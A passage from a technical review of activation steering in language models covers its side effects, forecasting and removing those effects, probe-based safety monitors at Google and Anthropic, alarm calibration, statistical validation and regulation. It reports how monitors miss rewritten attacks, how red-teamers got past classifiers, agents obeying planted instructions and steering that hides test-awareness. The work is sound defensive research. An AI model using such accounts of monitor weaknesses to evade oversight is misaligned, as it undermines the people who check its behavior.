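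People disagree about whether some side effects are good or bad. Steering against hallucination moved the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Siu and colleagues sensibly left political views out of the harmful and beneficial totals, but an unplanned shift of that size would worry most companies that run a chatbot.

Reasoning was the most stable area, with average entanglement below 2% for every target. Social behaviors and moral and political judgment changed the most. Researchers often check a steered model with exams of knowledge and reasoning, the abilities that steering disturbed least, so these checks can miss the larger changes. The evidence on social behaviors is less precise because a language model graded them. In earlier work, its agreement with human graders averaged a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 for two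 of the other datasets.

Two methods with the same aim may have different side effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, two methods reduced hallucinations in which the model adds unsupported claims. One also reduced the other kind, in which the model contradicts the text in the prompt, but the second made that kind worse. Researchers therefore can't establish the side effects of "steering against hallucination" in general, and have to test the particular vector, model and strength they intend to use.

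Gating, which restricts steering to inputs that resemble the target, helped in most cases. For refusal and hallucination, it roughly matched or exceeded the effect of the strongest ungated settings, with less entanglement. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, so the gate triggered steering on inputs that should not have been steered. Some entanglement also remained for the other behaviors. For example, gated steering against hallucination still left Llama-3.1-8B more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

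Lowering the steering strength is the other obvious remedy, but it also weakens the intended effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for 23 methods on two Gemma models, with tests of language quality, ability and safety. Target effects and side effects generally grew together. Every form of activation steering that produced a stronger target effect than prompting also did more damage, based on the paper's default average of side effects. One of the 23 methods was an all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, which had beaten prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that counts only fluency and relevance as side effects. The all-layer version also expressed the target concepts more strongly than prompting, but the wider set of tests showed more damage.

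Yang and colleagues also tested steering on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using vectors trained on other data. Steering often still had its target effect, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A team that tests for side effects only in English could therefore underestimate them in other languages.

### A matrix of 67 behaviors

Fixed benchmarks cover only what their designers thought to include. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to map side effects more completely. They listed 67 behaviors, from using analogies to detecting harmful intent, and measured how steering each one changed all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They excluded vectors that did not reliably change their target behavior, which left 47 to 52 vectors per model.

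Each entry in the resulting matrix describes the effect of steering behavior $i$ on behavior $j$. The researchers steered at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored each answer for all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, they fitted a line to see how the score for $j$ changed with the strength of steering. The entry is the average slope, multiplied by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths:

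$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96} \text{slope}_{ijp}$$

A simplified example has two prompts and steering strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a range of width 4. The steered behavior is using analogies, and the measured behavior is simplicity for beginners. On the first prompt, the simplicity score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.8, a slope of 0.2. On the second, it stays at 3.0, a slope of 0. The average slope is 0.1, and multiplying it by the width of 4 gives an entry of 0.4 points. The real entry for this pair of behaviors in Gemma-3-4B was 0.89.

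Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, depending on the model. Each vector typically affected 22 to 33 other behaviors. The median significant effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the largest exceeded one point. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control is reassuring but not thorough, because it covered only six entries of the matrix.

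Steering is less chaotic than the count of affected pairs suggests, because a single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. This pattern ranges from short, punchy answers to answers with more initiative, more examples and more step-by-step explanation. A vector that makes a model more talkative will therefore have side effects on many behaviors at once. Few of these are harms in themselves. Giving fewer examples, for instance, is arguably what researchers want when they steer toward minimal answers.

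Ong and colleagues checked whether the scoring model had simply given longer answers higher scores. Length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, and the pattern was much weaker in answers without steering, so steering seems to produce it. However, the pattern leaves much unexplained, including most of the effects on safety behaviors in the Gemma models.

A second language model rescored some of the answers and agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 important behaviors without seeing the scores, agreement reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four. The matrix is good evidence that steering changes many things that language models can recognize in text, but for some behaviors it is less clear that a human reader would see the same change.

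### Why similar directions do not mean similar effects

The cosine between two steering vectors cannot always predict their side effects. Many researchers would expect that if the vector for concise answers has a small cosine with the vector for refusal, steering one behavior will leave the other alone. But the cosine is the same in both directions, while the side effects can have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it *less* thorough. Among pairs in the matrix with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. For these pairs, a prediction based on the cosine must get one of the two signs wrong.

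This asymmetry can occur because the direction that produces a behavior can differ from the direction used to measure it. Suppose behavior A has the steering vector (1, 0), and its score is the first coordinate minus half the second. Behavior B has the steering vector (0, 1), and its score is the second coordinate plus half the first. Adding A's vector then raises B's score by 0.5, while adding B's vector lowers A's score by 0.5. The two vectors are perpendicular, so someone judging by their cosine would expect no side effects.

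In the real data, the best of several cosine measures explained at most 23% of the variation in effects. Ong and colleagues also tested a common safety check, whether a vector has a low cosine with the refusal direction. This cosine did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

This conflicts with an earlier study in which the same cosine did predict how much a vector weakened safety. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) cites that study, which Li co-wrote. The earlier study used requests designed to get around a model's refusals, whereas Ong and colleagues used ordinary prompts, some of them borderline. The cosine might be informative for one kind of prompt and not the other. Until someone tests both kinds on the same vectors, a low cosine is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

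### Forecasting side effects

Building the full matrix took about 128,000 steered answers per model. Ong and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict its entries from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers, without any steering. They trained a probe $r_j$ for each behavior at a later layer, and fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the activations at that layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast is

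$$\hat\Delta_{ij} \propto r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

They estimate what the steering vector $v_i$ becomes by the later layer, and how much this would raise the probe's score for behavior $j$. Swapping the two behaviors changes the formula, so it can predict that steering toward $i$ raises $j$ while steering toward $j$ lowers $i$. It also works for behaviors that have a probe but no working steering vector.

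In the 10% of cases where the forecast predicted the largest effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

Plain cosine similarity did almost as well, however. It was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth of cases, and in matched comparisons it did not differ significantly from the forecast for any model. If 18% to 26% of pairs have opposite signs and cosine must be wrong about one effect in each, this makes it wrong about only 9% to 13% of the effects across all pairs, so most of its errors must have other causes. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector, where its rank correlation with the measurements was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine.

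Neither is good enough to replace testing. When the forecast flagged an effect that turned out to be large, it was right about the direction at least 90% of the time. But the tenth of effects it flagged included only 18% to 23% of the large ones. It was also poor at choosing which behaviors to check first, since only 25% to 34% of the five behaviors it ranked highest for each vector had large effects. Picking the behaviors that other vectors had changed most raised that share to 42% to 54%, but this requires measurements from earlier steering. A developer could reasonably use past measurements to decide what to test, and the forecast as an early hint about whether a behavior will rise or fall.

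### Removing the part that weakens refusals

Steering a model toward a harmless goal can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Li and Kasneci asked whether this side effect comes from a part of the steering vector that isn't necessary for the intended effect. If so, one could remove that part and keep the rest.

They search for a direction to delete from the steering vector, just as ablation deletes a direction from an activation. An optimizer chooses this direction to make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. Two constraints apply. The new vector must produce nearly the same text as the original when the target behavior is relevant, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests. Whenever a candidate breaks a constraint, the optimizer gives that constraint more weight. (Li and Kasneci call the method CAST, but it has nothing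 to do with the gate of the same name.)

They tested vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and claiming self-awareness. The first four rows of the table show how often each model gave harmful answers under adversarial testing, averaged over the three behaviors. The last row shows how much of the original steering effect the new vector kept.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
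|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Steering effect kept | 104.9% | 87.6% | 112.6% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction recovered only a small part of the loss on two of the models. The learned direction recovered nearly all of it on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models. The benefit extended to kinds of adversarial request that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search. False refusals did not rise on ordinary instructions, and they rose by at most about 3 points over the unsteered model on the borderline requests in XSTest.

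The constraints were essential. Li and Kasneci repeated the search on Llama for the vector that makes the model accept correction. With both constraints, false refusals were 1.8 points lower than without steering. When they dropped the limit on false refusals, these rose by 13.2 points. With neither constraint, false refusals rose by 50.4 points, and the intended behavior also got much worse because the model refused most questions. Yet this last version had the best safety score, so an evaluation that counted only harmful answers would have ranked it first.

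Li and Kasneci conclude that the safety cost is a separable component of the vector, but their practical result is stronger than this explanation. If the optimizer had only removed a harmful component, the rate of harmful answers should have returned to the unsteered level, but on the Qwen models it fell below that level. On Qwen2.5-7B, it also fell below that level when the new vectors pushed in the opposite direction, whereas a component with a simple linear effect would help in one direction and hurt in the other. The search probably found vectors that make the model more cautious while still producing the target behavior, which is useful but different from removing a separate harmful component.

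The best number of directions to remove is also uncertain. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one cut the steering effect from 1.11 to 0.49 points, which Li and Kasneci take as a sign that removing one is best. But removing four or eight left the effect at about 0.95, so the low figure for two may reflect an unlucky search.

The method can protect only the behaviors its constraints cover. Here the constraints covered refusals and the steered behavior, but the typical vector in Ong and colleagues' matrix affected more than 20 other behaviors. To protect moral judgment or honesty as well, researchers would first have to notice that they were at risk, then add test prompts and a limit for each.

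## What validation for deployment would require

Once a system is in use, its developers no longer choose the inputs. Google and Anthropic have both put probes into products and published accounts of how they tested them. Their systems detect dangerous requests, then block them or pass them to a slower check. Both accounts show what it takes to deploy a detector, since neither system edits the model's activations. Steering a deployed model needs at least as much evidence, because a mistake changes the answer the user receives.

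### Probes for cyberattacks in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a Gemini model's activations to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the training prompts were short, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The researchers then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including requests hidden in very large codebases and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the text by reading it.

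| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
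| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because averaging diluted the signal. Suppose harmful text scores 4 per token and ordinary text scores −1. If half of a 200-token prompt is harmful, the average is 1.5 and the probe raises an alarm. With the same 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, which is too low to raise an alarm.

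Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but it means any single harmless token can set off the alarm. As a compromise, the selected probe averages the scores of ten neighboring tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

The team chose each threshold on data that differed from the test data. For harmless short prompts, for example, they set the threshold on requests unrelated to coding and tested it on coding requests. This simulates real use better than splitting one dataset in two. They also counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

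These findings informed the probes that Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini. But deliberate evasion remains a problem, since the selected probe missed more than two-fifths of the rewritten attacks. When a language model, Flash, judged only the cases where a probe was uncertain, the combination made fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

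### Probes in Claude's safeguards

Anthropic uses a similar combination to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

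The researchers ran this system for a month as a shadow deployment, meaning that it processed real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The probe raises too many alarms to block a user on each one, but it works well as a filter for the second classifier.

The shadow deployment is good evidence that false alarms are rare, because even if every flag was a mistake, the system wrongly flagged only about 1 in 2,000 exchanges. The deployment can't show how many attacks the system missed, because nobody knows which exchanges were attacks. To look for missed attacks, Anthropic relied on people who tried to break the safeguards. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

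This was the lowest rate of the four systems that Anthropic compared, but it is based on a single event. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the 0.019 measured for the previous generation. The evidence that the new system uses less compute and raises few false alarms is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

An overall flag rate can also hide differences between groups of users. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers that read the text did, so biologists might notice the extra flags even if the average user doesn't.

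Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from a probe that read all of the model's layers at once, so a monitor can work without anyone locating the behavior first. Steering along a direction at one layer, however, requires someone to choose the layer.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. In one test, a probe had to predict whether an AI agent would obey an instruction planted in text the agent read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92. Gao set the alarm threshold on separate data, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

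For example, suppose 92 of 100 harmless cases score below every attack and the other 8 score above every attack. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags those 8 harmless cases, so a detector limited to 5 false alarms catches no attacks.

The thresholds also failed to carry over to the test data. Two of Gao's main detectors, set to raise false alarms in at most 10% of harmless cases, raised them in 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the first detector would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases of obedience in advance, and the test had 38, so it formally counts as too small. But false alarms are measured only on the harmless cases, so that shortage doesn't affect this result.

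Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one case. An agent may take many steps on a task, and a monitor that checks every step gets many chances to interrupt it. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in ten checks is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A monitor that looks acceptable step by step would then interrupt two-fifths of harmless tasks. Developers should therefore set the limit for whatever unit their users experience, such as a task or a conversation.

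Gao found some evidence that probes can be useful. On a dataset where the task was to predict refusals, adding activations to a text-based detector raised detection from 61.3% to 71.9% at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. But none of the four datasets met all of Gao's requirements for a valid alarm.

### How many clean results are enough

Suppose testers try an intervention on $n$ independent inputs and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

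$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Galeone and colleagues' detection vector caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things. This result rules out only false-refusal rates above about 6%. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, they would have needed about 3,000 questions with no false refusals, or about 4,700 with one.

The same formula limits how strict a threshold can be. Gao needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, and at least 29 to keep them below 10%. One of the four datasets had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as a missing result rather than a false-alarm rate of zero. Readers could easily mistake the silence of Xun's gate for a rate of zero.

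The inputs have to be independent for these numbers to hold. Ten rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to ten.

Much off-target harm is a small loss of accuracy, which takes even more data to rule out. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 10% of questions, half in each direction, so there is no net loss. To have a 90% chance of showing with 95% confidence that any loss is below two percentage points, a team would need about 2,100 questions, each answered with and without steering.

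A regression suite, a fixed set of tests that the system must pass after every change, repeats this for each protected behavior. The suite should go well beyond knowledge exams, which missed large changes in refusals and social behavior in the studies of side effects. If an intervention must pass every test, adding tests raises the chance of rejecting a harmless one without making it easier for a harmful one to pass. A harmless intervention with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would pass all of them only 12% of the time.

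A team would do better to decide before testing how much loss it can accept on each behavior, and to use larger samples where that limit is tight, than to give in to the temptation to drop tests that fail.

### When the fault is rare

A detector or correction can look good on balanced test data and still do more harm than good where the fault is rare. The triage experiment is an example. At the highest strength, steering increased the number of detected hazards by 15 out of 144, or 10.4%. In that study, 6% of the real patient messages were hazards. Applied to 10,000 such messages, the same improvement would give

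$$10{,}000 \times 0.06 \times \frac{15}{144} \approx 62$$

more detected hazards. The other 9,400 messages are harmless, so every percentage point by which steering raises the false-alarm rate adds 94 false alarms. If steering raised it by 5 points, there would be 470 more false alarms, or between seven and eight for each additional hazard detected.

The model's accuracy before steering also matters. Basu and colleagues report that, without steering, the model flagged 3 of the 12 hazards among the real messages and 18 of the 188 harmless ones. At those rates, 10,000 messages would produce about 150 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so a clinic would already be checking six false alarms for each real hazard flagged.

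Whether 62 detections are worth the additional work depends on how serious the hazards are and how much time the staff have. But the clinic can't judge this without the steered model's false-alarm rate, which the published results don't include. The figure of 62 is also an optimistic forecast, because a physician wrote most of the hazard cases for the study.

Attacks on a chatbot may be much rarer. Suppose 100 of a million requests to Gemini were attempts at a cyberattack. If all of them were short, the selected probe would catch about 91. It flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts, so it would also raise about 7,000 false alarms, and only 1 alarm in 78 would be real. A second check is therefore valuable. A gated steering system could use the same design, with a probe that takes little compute to find candidates and a slower classifier to confirm them before the steering switches on.

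### Stopping a test early

Tests with thousands of inputs are expensive, so a team will want to look at the results before the end. This is harmless if it doesn't affect any decision. But if the team checks a conventional test at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies statistical bounds that stay valid however often someone looks. The simplest version starts from a standard margin of error for an average of $n$ scores between 0 and 1:

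$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, such as 0.05. To allow a look after every input, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at the $n$th look. These smaller chances add up to $\delta$, so the total chance of error is at most $\delta$. This more than doubles the margin after 1,000 inputs, from 4.3 to 9.5 percentage points.

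A better method treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose a team wants to show that an intervention fails on fewer than 2% of inputs. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets on every input that there will be no failure, and multiplies its money by

$$1 + b\,(0.02 - x)$$

where $x$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the size of the bet. With $b = 0.5$, each success multiplies the money by 1.01 and each failure by 0.51. If the true failure rate were 2%, the bets would be fair, and the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 would be at most 1 in 20. A higher failure rate would make the bets worse than fair. So when the money reaches 20, the team can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%.

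With no failures, this takes 302 inputs, and one failure adds about 68. Betting everything each time would take only 149, the same number the formula for clean results gives, but a single failure would then lose the whole stake and end the test. Asiaee's version adjusts the size of the bet as the results come in.

Asiaee tested whether restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small recovers at least 90% of its ability to complete a sentence with the right name. The betting method confirmed this after 102 prompts, while the simple bounds needed 1,875. In repeated runs, with results checked after every ten samples, the bounds were as reliable as guaranteed.

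A team can test suspicious requests more often than they occur in real traffic if it weights the results to correct for this. If these requests are 5% of real traffic but half of the test, each should count for 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each ordinary request for 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Asiaee uses weights of this kind when choosing interventions to test. The weights keep the estimate unbiased but don't necessarily reduce the number of samples needed. In a comparison on a small image classifier, concentrating on past failures took a median of 3,800 samples to confirm a borderline claim, compared with 1,217 for ordinary random sampling.

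None of this helps if the test uses the wrong inputs or the wrong interventions. One compressed version of that image classifier agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when Asiaee swapped about a tenth of its internal units between inputs, but only 68.9% of the time when he swapped half. It would meet a 95% standard only in the milder test. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but can't show that it measures the right thing.

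### Putting a steered model into use

Before deploying a steered model, a team should test whether a targeted prompt or a small LoRA adapter would work as well, since prompting beat most steering methods in AxBench. The team should put equal effort into tuning each option, because comparing the best of 30 steering settings with the first prompt someone wrote favors steering. Prompts and adapters can also have side effects, so they should go through the same regression suite.

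The test inputs have to come from the intended setting. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a refusal feature that researchers found with chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They also warn that if every doctor in the data is male, nobody can tell whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men, so editing the neuron may have unexpected effects when a female doctor appears.

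A team can also use a shadow deployment to test steering on realistic inputs. For a sample of real requests, the team would generate one answer with steering and one without, send users only the unsteered answer, and have reviewers compare the two without knowing which is which. This doubles the computation for the sampled requests, but no user receives a bad answer because of the test. The team could also measure how often the gate fires on real inputs, and reviewers could check how often it should have fired.

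If those results are good, the next step is to steer a small random share of live requests. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, that lets an operator change the steering vector, layers and strength for each request. The operator could also use it to leave steering off permanently for a random few percent of requests. Comparing these with the steered requests would show whether steering still helps if the users or their questions change.

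The gate's trigger count is the easiest thing to monitor. Suppose a gate normally fires on 500 of 10,000 requests a day. Chance alone would move that count by about 22 in either direction, so a day with 600 triggers calls for an investigation. If the gate stopped working, the count would fall to near zero. Someone also has to review a random sample of requests, including some on which the gate didn't fire.

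The team should also decide in advance what would make it switch the steering off, and who may do so. Switching it off doesn't undo anything the model has already done, so an agent that deletes files or sends messages needs stricter limits before launch than a chatbot whose answers people read before acting on them.

Steering a model during a safety audit, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, needs different evidence from steering in deployment. In an audit, side effects matter mainly if they distort the result, so a vector may be useful there but unfit for a product.

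### The comparison with medical tests

Evaluators of medical laboratory tests face a similar problem and commonly separate three questions. Analytical validity is whether the test measures a substance accurately and repeatably. Clinical validity is whether the result predicts the disease in the patients who will take the test. Clinical utility is whether patients do better when doctors use the test. A test can measure a protein accurately and predict a disease well but still not help patients if no treatment exists.

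For a probe, analytical validity includes giving the same result when hardware or software settings change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested this by changing the numerical precision and the number of requests processed at once. The probe's accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons when it read the user's prompt. Accuracy changed by up to 2.35 points when the probe read text the model had written, because the small numerical differences had led the model to write different text.

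The triage probe's high AUROC is some evidence of clinical validity, but few of the hazards came from real messages. To show clinical utility, researchers would have to test whether patients with urgent problems get help sooner when a clinic uses the probe. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* similarly recommends testing whether explanations improve people's decisions, because earlier studies suggest that they don't do so reliably.

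Sanchez and Yu add that average accuracy is not enough, and that evaluators should also report results for important subgroups and the worst errors.

Steering resembles a drug more than a medical test, because it changes the system it acts on. Its strength is like a dose: too little has no effect and too much does damage. This is a reason to run small trials before large ones and to keep reporting side effects after approval. The comparison is imperfect because a team can run the same model on the same prompt with and without steering, while a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Side effects of steering should therefore be much easier to find, so teams have less excuse for not checking for them.

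### When the model changes

Validation applies to one version of a system. A steering vector is a list of numbers whose effect depends on the model's weights, so the same vector may have a weaker or different effect after an update. Instruction tuning alone can change which layer matters most for recalling facts, as it did in Qwen3. A team that kept steering at the old layer could not assume that its earlier results still held.

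After any change to the weights, a team should rebuild or recheck the vector, reset the gate's threshold on fresh data and rerun the whole regression suite. A new system prompt, tool or group of users also changes the inputs, which can change the false-alarm rate. After a change in numerical precision, a shorter test may be enough if the probe reads only prompts, but not if it reads text the model writes.

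Regulators face the same question about medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI-based devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what the risks are. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

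These rules do not mention steering vectors, but they could still cover an edit that leaves the weights unchanged. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A vector that made a triage system flag more patients could plausibly qualify. Its developer would be in a stronger position if the original application had specified the permitted range of steering strengths, the tests to run and the results that would lead to switching the vector off.

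Basu and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires enough transparency for users of high-risk systems to detect malfunctions, and that under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, clinicians should be able to identify errors. They recommend that regulators ask for direct evidence that an interpretability tool helps people find and correct errors.
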